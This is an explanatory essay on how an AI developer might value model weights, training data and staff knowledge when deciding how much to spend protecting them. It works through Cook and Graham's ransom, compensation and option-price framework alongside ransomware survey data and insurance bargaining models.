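# Valuing model weights, training data and other irreplaceable assets when deciding how much to protect them

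## What makes an asset irreplaceable, and the ways it can be lost

An irreplaceable asset is one that its owner cannot, or would not, replace by buying another. Someone deciding how much to spend on protecting a car can start with the price of a similar car. The owner of family photographs has no such price to start with, but still has to decide whether a fireproof box is worth the money. Economists have worked on this kind of problem since about 1970, often to value health and human life. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face a version of it, because much of what they own has no close match on any market.

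### What an AI developer holds

Today's AI models are neural networks, large webs of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a "weight", and developers train a model by showing it many examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls all the numbers a model learns this way "model weights". They are stored as a file, which ran to terabytes for the largest models of 2024. Anyone with the file, suitable chips and an outline of the network's structure can run the model.

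Training data is the material the model learns from, such as text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. Developers also filter it, remove duplicates and pay people to label examples. Institutional knowledge is what the staff know about how to make all this work, and it is spread across their memories, notes and records rather than stored in a single file. It includes which experiments failed, why a setting has its current value and where a dataset came from.

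A developer could spend almost any amount on protecting each of these assets. For weights alone, RAND recommends that developers cut the number of people with access, gather all copies on a few monitored systems and hire outsiders to attack their defences. These measures cost money, and some slow down the researchers who need the weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that model weights now represent billions of dollars of research and development, but that the resources for securing AI are finite. Money spent on guarding weights can't be spent on archiving data or keeping an experienced engineer. Nobody can judge whether a control is worth its cost without some value for the asset. RAND's security levels rank defences by the strength of the attacker they can withstand, but RAND leaves open which models deserve which level, so developers still need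 a valuation.

### The brooch

*The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) gives a precise definition, which starts from the owner's valuation of a thing, meaning the smallest payment that would fully make up for losing it. This value cannot be lower than what other people would pay, because then the owner would do better to sell. It also cannot be higher than the price of something the owner regards as equivalent, because the owner could buy that instead. For a share certificate, the two limits are the same, so the owner's valuation equals the market price. For most other things there is a gap between the limits, and for some there is no upper limit.

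Cook and Graham give the example of a woman who inherits a diamond brooch. She could sell it for $200, but another that she likes equally well would cost her $500 at retail. She probably values the brooch somewhere in between, say at $350. If a thief takes it and an insurer pays her $500, she will keep the money, because a brooch is worth only $350 to her. Shops sell equivalents, but she would not buy one. Cook and Graham therefore call something replaceable only if its owner both can and would replace it after full compensation. Everything else is irreplaceable, either because the owner can find no equivalent on the market or because she would not buy one even if fully compensated.

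What counts as "equivalent" here depends entirely on the owner's tastes. Cook and Graham remark that every snowflake and every Chevrolet is unique, but that physical differences have no effect on behaviour if the owner thinks them unimportant. So an expert cannot tell whether an asset is irreplaceable by inspecting it. For the same reason, the value of an irreplaceable asset can change with the owner's wealth, whereas the market price sets the value of a replaceable one however rich the owner is.

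### Matters of degree

In practice, irreplaceability is a matter of degree, although the definition is binary. Some substitutes come much closer to the original than others, and an AI developer's assets span most of that range.

A developer that lost every copy of a model's weights could train the model again, though RAND notes that this would take all the original data, computing power and algorithmic refinements. The cost of the first run, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, gives some idea of what a second would cost. Retraining would also take time. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first main stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In practice, the second run would also produce different weights. Customers might never notice the difference, but a team that had spent a year studying the original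 model's quirks certainly would.

If a developer lost a year-old model and was paid the full cost of retraining it, it might spend the money on a newer and better model instead. In that case the old weights are irreplaceable for the same reason as the brooch, and the cost of retraining overstates what they were worth. The cost of retraining can also be an underestimate, because a model that arrives in four months is not equivalent to one that earns money today. A developer with paying customers might therefore value its weights at far more than the cost of retraining. That cost is usually the easiest number to find, but the weights may be worth more or less.

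Training data varies more in how replaceable it is. RAND observes that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. They can mostly do so again, though some web pages will have vanished. They can also pay people to label examples again, but they cannot record again how users responded to a model that no longer runs. A single dataset may mix all of these, so a developer could rebuild nine tenths of it in a month but never replace the rest.

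Institutional knowledge is the hardest asset to classify as replaceable or irreplaceable. If an engineer leaves who was the only one to understand why a training run kept failing, colleagues can sometimes rediscover the reason by repeating the experiments, but they may not realize that this knowledge has been lost.

### Destruction, copying and corruption

So far "loss" has meant destruction, where the owner no longer has the asset because of a fire, a failed disk or a mistaken command that deletes the only copy. For digital files, this is often the smallest concern, because keeping a spare copy elsewhere lets the owner recover them.

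When a thief copies model weights, the owner keeps the original but loses control over who else has them. RAND counts one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were then among the most capable in the world, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither company had to retrain its model. A rival that wants to reproduce the weights needs everything that went into the original, while a thief needs little beyond the computing power to run them, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, says that a competitor with a stolen copy eliminates the original provider's advantage entirely. That fairly describes the worst case for a company whose only product is the model, but it seems too strong as a general rule,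 since the competitor still has to find customers and the stolen model ages. Copying can also cause external harm, meaning damage to people other than the owner, for instance if the thief uses the model for attacks that the developer's safeguards would have blocked.

Silent corruption is a change to the file that nobody notices at the time. The owner still has and controls the asset, but it is no longer what the owner believes it to be. The cause may be an accident or an attack. Gekker and colleagues list sabotage and data poisoning as threats alongside theft. In data poisoning, an attacker adds bad examples to the training data so that the model learns something its developer never intended. The damage grows with use. *CloakLM* describes developers serving one fixed version of the weights across millions of requests, so a flaw in that version reaches everyone who relies on it. Backups help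 only if somebody can still identify a copy from before the change.

The same file can therefore be worth a fortune to protect against one kind of loss and next to nothing against another. Some stylised cases:

| File | If destroyed | If copied by a rival | If silently altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model sold as an online service, with good backups | A few hours' interruption | Possibly most of the model's future profit | Faulty answers to customers until somebody notices |
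| Weights that the developer has already released to the public | Almost nothing, since others hold copies | Nothing | Faulty answers from the developer's own service |
| Unfiltered text from public websites | The cost of collecting it again | Little, since the rival could collect it too | A possible flaw in every model trained on it |
| Records of past user conversations, with no backup | A permanent gap | Harm to the users, and an advantage for the rival | Wrong conclusions about what users want |

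Institutional knowledge does not fit neatly into the table because one event can cause two losses. RAND mentions that a model's design is small enough to leave a company "in the mind of an engineer". If the only engineer who fully understood the design joins a competitor, the old employer loses the knowledge and the competitor gains it.

### Why an appraisal does not settle the value

Professional appraisers value assets in three standard ways, and the International Valuation Standards (*IVS effective 31 January 2025*, 2024) set out when each is reliable.

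- The cost approach asks what it would take to buy or build something equally useful, less an allowance for obsolescence, and it works well only if a substitute could be ready soon enough that nobody would pay much extra to have the original now.
- The market approach looks at what identical or similar assets have sold for, but intangible assets differ a great deal from one another and seldom change hands separately from the rest of a business.
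- The income approach adds up the future earnings due to the asset, discounted to the present, and for weights that means separating what the weights earn from what the chips, the staff and the brand earn alongside them.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that each valuation approach fails for data and models if used alone. For data, *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026) finds that accounting rules support only the cost approach when there is no active market, and that the resulting figure is often too low because it ignores scarcity and quality. The valuation standards warn against using several approaches and averaging the results. If the results diverge widely, the appraiser should find out why.

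The with-and-without method, one version of the income approach, has a further problem that better data would not fix. It compares the business as it is with the same business minus the asset, holding everything else constant. That is close to what a developer needs to estimate the loss if an asset is destroyed. It does not fit theft by copying, because the developer has the asset in both scenarios and the competition is what changes.

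### Expected utility, and protection versus insurance

Because an irreplaceable asset has no adequate market price, economists turn to the owner's preferences, which they usually describe with expected utility. Utility is a number representing how good the decision-maker considers an outcome. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Under the theory, the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility.

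Suppose a household has $30,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fire that costs it $10,000, for an average loss of $10 a year. If its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth, a common textbook assumption under which each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, its expected utility is the same as if it had $29,987.84 for certain. It would therefore pay up to $12.16 a year to eliminate the risk. The extra $2.16 reflects risk aversion.

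That money can go to protection, which lowers the chance of the loss, or to insurance, which leaves the chance unchanged and pays out afterwards. Cook and Graham borrow an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser to show how the two interact. A community without fire insurance is willing to pay $12,000 a year to hire a fire engine, although the engine prevents only one fire a year, which would have done $10,000 of damage. A thousand households like the one above would agree to this, since together they would pay up to $12,160. But if they could set up an insurance pool, each would pay in $10 and any victim would get the full $10,000 back. The engine would then save them only $10,000 a year, which is less than its rent, so they would do better not to hire it.

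Insurance can stand in for the fire engine here because money makes the victims whole. With an irreplaceable asset the payout arrives and the asset is still gone. An insurer could refund the cost of retraining a model but could not supply the missing months, and no payment makes a thief's copy disappear. Cook and Graham capture this by giving the owner two utility functions, one for the state of the world in which the asset is lost and one for the state in which it is kept. If *p* is the probability of loss and *W* is the owner's wealth in each state, then

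Expected utility = *p* × U_lost(*W*_lost) + (1 − *p*) × U_kept(*W*_kept)

The owner is better off with the asset than without it at any given level of wealth, so U_kept is always the higher of the two. Protection lowers *p*, while insurance moves wealth from the kept state to the lost one. Wealth can differ between the two states even without insurance. In Cook and Graham's example, someone who loses an arm also loses future earnings.

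This framework was meant for individuals and fits companies less well. If a developer cared only about profit, losing its weights would just reduce its wealth, though by an amount that is hard to measure, and one utility function would be enough. Two are needed when the people in charge also care about something money can't restore, such as what a stolen model does to other people. The ransom, which is the amount they would pay to undo a loss that has already happened, then depends on how far apart the two functions are.

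## Ransom, compensation and insurance

Cook and Graham measure the distance between the two utility functions in dollars. They call the owner's utility function Ua if the asset is lost and Ub if it is kept, and assume the owner is risk-averse in both cases.

Suppose the owner has lost the asset and somebody offers to return it for a price. The most the owner would pay is the ransom, *R*, which solves

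Ua(*W*) = Ub(*W* − *R*)

On the left, the owner keeps the money and goes without the asset. On the right, the owner has the asset back and is poorer by *R*. Now suppose instead that the owner still has the asset and somebody offers money for giving it up for certain. The least the owner would accept is the compensation, *C*, which solves

Ua(*W* + *C*) = Ub(*W*)

The owner pays the ransom, so it cannot exceed the owner's wealth. If the owner would give up all of that wealth and still consider it a good deal, the first equation has no solution, and Cook and Graham set *R* equal to *W*. Somebody else pays the compensation, so it has no such limit. If no sum of money would make the owner as well off as before, *C* is infinite. Most people would put their own life in this class, but Cook and Graham cite the economist E. J. Mishan's qualification that a destitute man might well sacrifice himself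 for a starving family, so *C* can be finite for a poor person and infinite for a richer one. The directors of an AI company might likewise feel that no payment could make up for a theft that led to mass deaths, but they could not pay more than the company has to undo it.

When both numbers are finite, they differ only because of wealth. An owner who accepts *C* and gives up the asset now has *W* + *C* and no asset, and would pay exactly *C* to reverse the deal. So the compensation at one level of wealth is the ransom at a higher one:

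*C*(*W*) = *R*(*W* + *C*(*W*))

If richer owners would pay a larger ransom for an asset, then *C* must be larger than *R*. Cook and Graham call such an asset "normal", the usual economics term for things people want more of as they get richer. They had the impression that most irreplaceable assets are normal for most owners, and could not think of a clear example of the opposite. For a replaceable asset, *R* and *C* both equal the market price.

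### A developer with $10 billion

Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion besides the weights of its best model, and its directors would find losing the weights exactly as bad as losing half of that money. One of the examples in Cook and Graham's appendix fits this case:

Ua(*W*) = ln(*aW*), Ub(*W*) = ln(*bW*), with *b*/*a* = 2

With wealth in billions of dollars, the ransom *R* satisfies 10*a* = *b*(10 − *R*). Since *b* is twice *a*, *R* is $5 billion. The compensation *C* satisfies *a*(10 + *C*) = 10*b*, so *C* is $10 billion. The directors would pay $5 billion to undo the loss, but would want $10 billion to agree to it. If the developer had $20 billion instead, both figures would double.

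This is a strong wealth effect, since each extra dollar of wealth adds 50 cents to the ransom. If the directors valued the weights only for the $5 billion in future profit they would bring, both *R* and *C* would be $5 billion, however rich the company became. The two companies would pay the same ransom but buy very different amounts of insurance.

### How much insurance the owner buys

Suppose an insurer offers fair insurance, so that a dollar of cover costs *p* dollars when the probability of loss is *p*. If the loss happens, which it does with probability *p*, that dollar of cover leaves the owner 1 − *p* dollars richer. If it doesn't happen, which has probability 1 − *p*, the owner is *p* dollars poorer. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives *p*(1 − *p*) in both cases. So the owner should buy more cover as long as an extra dollar does more good after a loss than it does otherwise,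 and should stop when

Ua′(*W*a) = Ub′(*W*b)

Here Ua′ and Ub′ are the utility of an extra dollar, and *W*a and *W*b are the owner's wealth with and without a loss, after the premium and any payout.

Full insurance means enough cover that the owner would not mind whether the loss happened, so Ua(*W*a) = Ub(*W*b). By the definition of the ransom, the owner must then be exactly *R*(*W*a) richer after a loss than without one.

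With a replaceable asset, the owner reaches both conditions at the same point. Someone whose car burns, and who gets the full price of another, ends up with the same car and the same money as if there had been no fire. An extra dollar is worth the same either way, so a risk-averse owner buys full cover. For a normal irreplaceable asset, the definition of the ransom implies (by differentiating it) that

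Ua′(*W*) = Ub′(*W* − *R*) × (1 − *R*′)

where *R*′ is how much the ransom rises with each extra dollar of wealth. If *R*′ is positive, a fully insured owner gets less out of an extra dollar after a loss than out of one when all is well. That owner has bought too much insurance. Cook and Graham's surprising conclusion is that a risk-averse person will turn down some cover for a normal irreplaceable asset even at a perfectly fair price.

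The developer in the example buys no insurance. Because ln(*aW*) = ln *a* + ln *W*, losing the weights lowers the directors' utility by ln 2 at any level of wealth and does not change what an extra dollar is worth to them. They have $10 billion whether or not the weights are lost, so they gain nothing by moving money from one case to the other. If the chance of loss is 1%, a policy that pays $5 billion has a fair premium of $50 million, and buying it would hurt the directors as much as giving up $9.4 million. Full insurance would require about $9.9 billion of cover and would hurt them as much as giving up $30 million.

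The appendix contains other utility functions that give the same *R* and *C* but lead to different purchases. The table compares three of them with the case of a pure source of profit, again for an owner with $10 billion and a 1% chance of loss. *W* is in billions of dollars.

| Utility after a loss, and without one | Ransom | Compensation | Cover bought at a fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
| U(*W*) and U(*W* + 5), for any risk-averse U | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
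| −exp(−0.1*W*) and −exp(−0.2*W*) | $5 billion | $10 billion | About $3 billion |
| ln(*W*) and ln(2*W*) | $5 billion | $10 billion | None |
| *W* and 2*W* | $5 billion | $10 billion | None, and the owner bets everything on keeping the asset |

The last owner sounds absurd, but Cook and Graham give milder everyday examples. A household should insure each member for what that person contributes financially, plus the cost of a funeral. For a dependent child that amount is negative, yet few people would conclude that the parents put a low value on the child. A sports fan would normally bet against the home team, as consolation if it loses. But a fan who enjoys money more after a win may bet on the team instead, even if the fan rates its chances no higher than the bookmaker does.

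How much insurance an owner buys depends on how useful money would be after the loss, not on how bad the loss would be. Owners still insure the purely financial part. A developer that would have to spend $100 million on retraining would want $100 million of cover at a fair price, but an outsider who read the policy would learn only the retraining cost, not the full value of the weights. Real insurers charge more than the fair premium and worry that insured owners will get careless, so actual cover tends to be even lower. A developer with no cover might still pay a great deal to make the loss less likely.

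### What people say they would pay for their files

Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for a key, gives researchers a concrete way to ask people about *R* and *C*. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) interviewed 149 people about how much they would pay to recover lost files and how much compensation they would want for losing them. A fifth would pay up to £100 but wanted at least £400 in compensation.

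Cartwright, Cartwright and Xue (2021) found a larger gap in *The value of data*, when they asked a representative sample of 2,002 people in the UK similar questions. About half named a figure. The median was £50 to recover all the files on their main device and £700 in compensation for losing them. The compensation question mentioned criminals whom the police had caught, so some people may have asked for more because they felt wronged. In a second survey, of 404 people with jobs, the researchers therefore left out the criminals and asked how much people would want for deleting their files as part of an experiment. The median rose to £5,000, while the median payment to recover files was only £100. In a third survey, the researchers named the price, and only 16% of those offered £500 said they would probably or definitely delete their files.

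A wealth effect can't plausibly explain this. Someone who gave both median answers in the first survey would pay £50 to recover the files. By Cook and Graham's equation, the same person with £700 more should be willing to pay £700, which means spending 93 pence of every additional pound on recovering files. For the second survey the figure is 98 pence. So at least one of the two questions must be measuring something besides *R* or *C*.

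Cartwright and colleagues think that compensation also covers the psychological harm of the loss, and they prefer it as a measure of what victims suffer. They put it at roughly £700 to £1,000 for an average person. One of their arguments is that people who knew good security practice would pay less than others to recover their files but wanted more in compensation. They presume that such people can restore their files without paying. But this result comes from the second survey, in which everyone was told to imagine having no backup. It seems at least as likely that people who know about security dislike paying for recovery on principle, or doubt that it works. A developer that asks its own managers to value a dataset should expect a similar gap, and should ask both what they would pay to recover it and what compensation they would want for losing it.

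These surveys were about losing access to files, which security researchers call a loss of availability. A thief who threatens to publish the files threatens their confidentiality instead. *Valuation of Confidentiality and Availability in a Personal Ransomware Attack Scenario* (Gassmann, Beck and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Each participant saw one of two realistic ransom notes. One said that, without paying, they could use the computer again only by resetting it and losing every file. The other said that the computer still worked, but that the attackers would publish its contents. The researchers first asked participants what they would do with 72 hours left. They then asked how much participants would pay if nothing had worked, 15 minutes remained and payment was easy.

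Of the 857 German participants whose answers the researchers kept, 43.7% would pay something for availability and 38.6% for confidentiality, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who would pay, the median was €50 in both groups. The amounts were slightly higher for confidentiality, but only because of the participants from universities, whose median was €100 for confidentiality and €50 for availability. Among people recruited from a paid online platform, the median was €30 for confidentiality and €50 for availability.

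The reasons for paying differed more between availability and confidentiality than the amounts did. People with good backups were less likely to pay for availability, but backups made no difference to paying for confidentiality. People with higher incomes were more likely to pay for availability, which fits Cook and Graham's idea of a normal asset, but Gassmann and colleagues found no such effect for confidentiality.

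Their numbers should be treated with some caution. In early tests, people kept confusing the threat of publication with more familiar ransomware, and the researchers eventually excluded 34% of those who saw the publication threat, compared with 26% of the others. Participants who believed the criminals would keep their word were more likely to pay, so the answers reflect trust as well as the value of the files. 17% of the participants said they had experienced ransomware in real life, but none had paid.

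### What companies pay, and what they get for it

Companies pay far more than individuals, and the sums have grown quickly. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites one professional negotiator whose clients paid an average of $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 and $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. The latest figures come from two reports by Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) gives an average payment of $1,025,278 and a median of $400,000 for the third quarter of 2026. For the previous quarter, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) gives a median of $150,000 and an average of $1,880,612, which was raised by a few very large payments, several of them from law firms. Both measures change so much between quarters that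 neither is much use as a typical price.

Veeam, which owns Coveware, reports in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that 19% of Coveware's clients paid a ransom in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 15% where attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. Both were record lows. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports a similar share, just under 21%, for clients of the security firm GuidePoint, though that is only about six of 29 companies. But Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims paid when attackers encrypted their data. These sources cover different groups of victims, and Veeam notes that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample.

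Meurs and colleagues studied 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, mostly from Dutch police files. Victims who could restore everything from backups were much less likely to pay. Help Net Security's *What makes ransomware victims less likely to pay up?* reports that, in the same data, 40% of victims paid if the attackers had also stolen data, compared with 25% if they had not. Gassmann and colleagues point out that the link between theft and paying was no longer statistically significant in a later analysis, so the theft may not explain the difference. Among victims who paid, those whose data had been stolen still paid 4.4 times as much.

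A company that pays for a decryption key usually gets one that works. Among the paying victims in the Dutch data, 2.5% never received a key and 6.7% received one that was late, incomplete or at first unusable. The victim can test a key at once but can't verify a promise to delete stolen data, since the thief may have other copies or have passed some on.

Several recent cases show that criminals' promises to delete stolen data or keep a theft secret are unreliable. When police took down the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they found data that the group had promised to delete in return for payment. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second group turned out to have samples and was making its own threats. Later in 2026, chat logs leaked from the Silent Ransom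 Group, which targets law firms. Coveware says several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret could be identified from the logs.

The ransom *R* is the price of going from certain loss to certain recovery. Buying a working decryption key comes close to that. With a leak, payment can't buy recovery, because no thief can make the owner the only holder of the data again. The payment buys at most a lower chance of publication, so it is more like an option price, the sum worth paying in advance to reduce a risk. A developer is in a worse position if a rival has copied its model weights. The rival wants to use the weights and has no reason to sell them back, and if it did take money to delete them, the developer could not check that it had.

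### Why the payment is not the ransom

Even when paying restores the asset completely, the price depends on bargaining. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, models this as a game between an insurer, a firm and an attacker. The ransom depends mainly on the harm *b* that the firm suffers if it refuses to pay and the sum *s* that the attacker could make by selling the stolen data elsewhere. Suppose *b* is $10 million, *s* is $2 million, and the attacker knows both figures. If the attacker makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it will be for $10 million, the most an uninsured firm would pay to avoid the harm. If the firm can haggle on equal terms, they settle halfway between *s* and *b*, at $6 million.

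Now suppose the firm has insurance that pays *M*r if it gives in to the demand and *M*b if it refuses. The most it will pay is

*b* − *M*b + *M*r

If the insurer covers the whole cost of refusing, *M*b equals *b*, and the firm no longer has any reason to spend its own money on the ransom, so it will pay only what the insurer reimburses. The insurer sets that at $2 million, just enough that the attacker prefers payment to selling the data. Insurance has cut the demand from $10 million to $2 million, and the insurer never has to pay for the $10 million of harm.

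This works only if the attacker can see the policy, because otherwise the attacker has to guess. If attackers expect insurers to reimburse $7 million, they will demand $7 million, and insurers who expect that demand will offer $7 million of cover. Perdikakis shows that any figure from $2 million to $10 million can be self-fulfilling in this way. Attackers who can't see the policy do better than those who can, but no better than they would against uninsured firms.

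Insurance can leave firms worse off when they are short of cash. Suppose a firm can raise only $4 million at short notice. Without an insurance market, the attacker demands that amount. If insurance is sold and attackers can't see who has it, the demand might settle at $7 million, because insured firms can pay it. An uninsured firm faces the same demand, cannot meet it, and suffers the full $10 million of harm. A monopoly insurer can therefore charge firms the whole difference between being insured and uninsured, which leaves them worse off than if nobody sold insurance. Perdikakis proposes capping cover for ransom payments instead of banning it, with the cap ideally near *s* and in any case below what the firm could pay by itself.

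The model assumes that attackers keep their promises, which LockBit did not, so it fits ransoms paid for decryption keys better than ransoms paid to keep stolen data private. It also predicts that insured and uninsured firms will pay equally often if they have enough cash to cover the ransom. Meurs and colleagues found no evidence that insurance makes victims more likely to pay. Their finding is consistent with this prediction but is not a strong test of it.

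The firm has $10 million at stake in each of these cases, but it may pay $2 million, $4 million, $6 million or $10 million. The payment depends on the attacker's other options, the firm's cash and what each side knows about the other, none of which affects what the asset is worth to its owner. If a company pays $400,000 of its own money for a working key, we can infer that its ransom *R* was at least $400,000, but it could have been fifty times as much.

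Refusals are even harder to interpret. The victim may have good backups, distrust the criminals, object to paying them or lack the money. The demand may also have been more than most victims would pay. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* estimates that a criminal facing people like those in its survey would make the most profit by demanding around £950, which only about one in ten would pay. Larger companies can often negotiate, and Meurs and colleagues found that victims were more likely to pay after a high opening demand and a big discount than after a low fixed price. They attribute this to selection, since attackers open high with victims who look able to pay, and negotiations that reach a large discount mostly involve victims who were already inclined to pay.

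The developer in the running example would pay up to $5 billion to recover weights it had lost completely. A thief who held the only copy, but could neither run the model nor find another buyer, might settle for a few million.

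## Option price: what a lower risk of loss is worth

Protection buys only a lower probability of loss. This is much less than a ransom buys, which is the return of an asset that is already gone. A developer that moves its model weights to a safer system would probably have kept them anyway, and may still lose them despite the new system, but it pays for the system whether or not the weights are lost.

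The option price is the most an owner would pay on those terms. Suppose a measure cuts the probability of loss from *p* to *q*. The option price, *OP*, solves

*p* × Ua(*W*) + (1 − *p*) × Ub(*W*) = *q* × Ua(*W* − *OP*) + (1 − *q*) × Ub(*W* − *OP*)

The left side is the owner's expected utility without the measure. On the right, the loss is less likely, but the owner is poorer by *OP* whether or not it happens.

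Take again the developer with $10 billion whose directors would find losing the weights exactly as bad as losing half of that money. With their logarithmic utility functions, the equation reduces to

*OP* = *W* × (1 − (*a*/*b*)^(*p* − *q*))

Since *b* is twice *a*, the directors would pay up to $69.1 million to lower the probability of loss by one percentage point. A common shortcut, the expected ransom, multiplies the cut in probability by the ransom *R*, which gives only $50 million (1% of $5 billion). Directors who relied on the shortcut would turn down a $60 million control, although by their own preferences they would be better off with it.

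As a share of the expected ransom, the gap narrows as the cut gets larger:

| Cut in the probability of loss | Option price | Expected ransom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $69.1 million | $50 million |
| 10 points | $670 million | $500 million |
| 50 points | $2.93 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 100 points | $5 billion | $5 billion |

In the last row, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the measure prevents an otherwise certain loss. The equation for the option price then becomes Ua(*W*) = Ub(*W* − *OP*), which is the definition of the ransom, so the option price equals the ransom for any owner.

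The gap arises because each purchase of safety leaves the directors poorer and less willing to pay for the next. If they faced certain loss and bought safety one percentage point at a time, they would pay $69.1 million for the first point, when they still had $10 billion, but only $34.8 million for the hundredth. The hundred payments would total $5 billion, an average of $50 million each. The expected ransom values every point at that average, which is pulled down by the smaller payments the directors would make after spending much of their money.

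Compensation works the same way in reverse. If the directors were sure of keeping the weights and were paid to accept a risk of loss one percentage point at a time, they would want $69.6 million for the first point. By the last point, the earlier payments would have made them nearly twice as rich, and they would want $138 million. The payments total $10 billion, which is *C*.

### The value of a small cut

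Most security measures change the probability of loss by a few percentage points at most, so they can be valued using the initial rate at which the option price rises as that probability falls. This rate is the protection value, *V*. In the example, it equals *W* × ln(*b*/*a*), or $6.93 billion. Multiplying it by 0.01, for a one-point reduction, gives $69.3 million, very close to the exact option price.

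Cook and Graham derive *V* for any owner who can buy fair insurance. They ask how much expected wealth the owner would need at each probability of loss to stay equally well off. *V* is the slope of that curve:

*V* = *W*a − *W*b + (Ub(*W*b) − Ua(*W*a)) / Ub′(*W*b)

*W*a and *W*b are again the owner's wealth with and without a loss, after the owner has chosen how much insurance to buy. The fraction converts the utility at stake into dollars by dividing it by the utility of an extra dollar. The difference *W*a − *W*b is the money the owner has moved into the loss case through insurance. A lower risk makes this insurance cheaper, so the value of protection includes the saving.

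A fully insured owner of a replaceable asset does not mind whether the loss happens, so the fraction is zero and *V* equals the amount of cover. For a normal irreplaceable asset, the amount of cover is always less than *V*. The directors in the example buy no cover, although *V* is $6.93 billion.

Cook and Graham also prove that for a normal asset *V* lies between the ransom and the compensation. A risk-averse owner's utility curve bends downwards, so it lies below any straight line that touches it. Starting from the definition of *C*, this means that

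Ub(*W*b) = Ua(*W*b + *C*) < Ua(*W*a) + (*W*b + *C* − *W*a) × Ua′(*W*a)

An owner who has bought the right amount of insurance gets the same utility from an extra dollar in both cases, so Ua′(*W*a) equals Ub′(*W*b). Putting the inequality into the formula for *V* makes everything cancel except *V* < *C*. The same steps with the definition of *R* give *V* > *R*. So

*R*(*W*a) < *V* < *C*(*W*b)

In the example, *R* is $5 billion, *V* is $6.93 billion and *C* is $10 billion. But *R* and *C* only set bounds on *V*. The owner with exponential utility functions has the same *R* and *C* as the directors, but this owner's *V* is about $8 billion when the chance of loss is 1%.

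*V* is zero for the owner with utilities *W* and 2*W*, who bets everything on keeping the asset. A lower risk of loss makes the owner more likely to keep the asset but also worsens the odds on the bet, and Cook and Graham show that these two effects cancel exactly. If nobody will take the bet, removing a 1% risk is worth $50 million to the same owner.

Cook and Graham point out that if courts make companies pay full compensation for an irreplaceable loss, the companies will spend more than is efficient on preventing such losses, because *C* is larger than *V*.

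### When the shortcut fails

The gap between the expected ransom and the option price depends on how much the asset matters compared with everything else the owner has. Suppose the directors cared so much about the weights that *b*/*a* was 100 instead of 2. They would then pay $9.9 billion of their $10 billion as a ransom, so the expected ransom for one point is $99 million, while the option price is $450 million. *R* can't exceed the owner's wealth, and it is already so close to that limit that it can hardly rise further, however terrible the loss would be.

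*V* is $46 billion in this case, more than four times what the developer owns. It can exceed the developer's wealth because it is a rate of payment per unit of reduction in the probability of loss. The directors could never pay $46 billion, but they can pay close to $460 million to lower that probability by one percentage point.

The shortcut is good enough for a dataset at the other extreme, for which the same developer would pay a ransom of $50 million. With logarithmic utility, *V* is $50.13 million and *C* is $50.25 million, so the developer would do better to spend its time estimating the change in risk. Even for the weights in the running example, a control that might cut the risk by between half a point and two points is worth between $34.6 million and $138 million, a much wider range than the gap between $50 million and $69.1 million.

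### The dispute over option value

Economists spent about twenty years arguing over the same gap in a different setting, the protection of parks and rivers. They usually started from "surplus", the most that someone would pay for a project if they already knew how things would turn out. Expected surplus is the average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a measure that protects an asset, the surplus is *R* if the asset would otherwise have been lost and zero if not, so expected surplus is the expected ransom. "Option value" is the option price minus expected surplus. (Quasi-option value, despite its name, is a different concept, about the chance to learn more before making an irreversible choice.)

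Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace the argument to the economist Burton Weisbrod. In 1964 he imagined a private owner of a park like Sequoia National Park who charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If this revenue does not cover the costs, the owner will close the park. Weisbrod argued that many people who might visit one day would also pay to keep it open, but the owner cannot charge them for this option value. A critic named Long replied that option value was only "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", so adding it would count the same benefit twice.

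In *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, Zeckhauser (1969) disagreed with Weisbrod for another reason. Visitors who must pay as much at the gate as the visit is worth to them gain nothing from the park being open, so they would pay nothing in advance for the chance to go.

Economists then disagreed about whether option value was positive. Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman concluded in 1971 that it could never be negative for risk-averse people. A year later, Richard Schmalensee concluded that it could have either sign. If Cicchetti and Freeman were right, studies that relied on expected surplus had been undervaluing wild places.

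Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, traced the disagreement to two assumptions made by Cicchetti and Freeman, and found that Schmalensee was right without them. Cicchetti and Freeman had assumed that people's income was the same in every future, and that anyone who could buy at the agreed price would be equally happy whether or not they turned out to want the good. The option in their analysis therefore guaranteed its buyer a fixed level of utility, and Anderson remarks that very few real investments do that.

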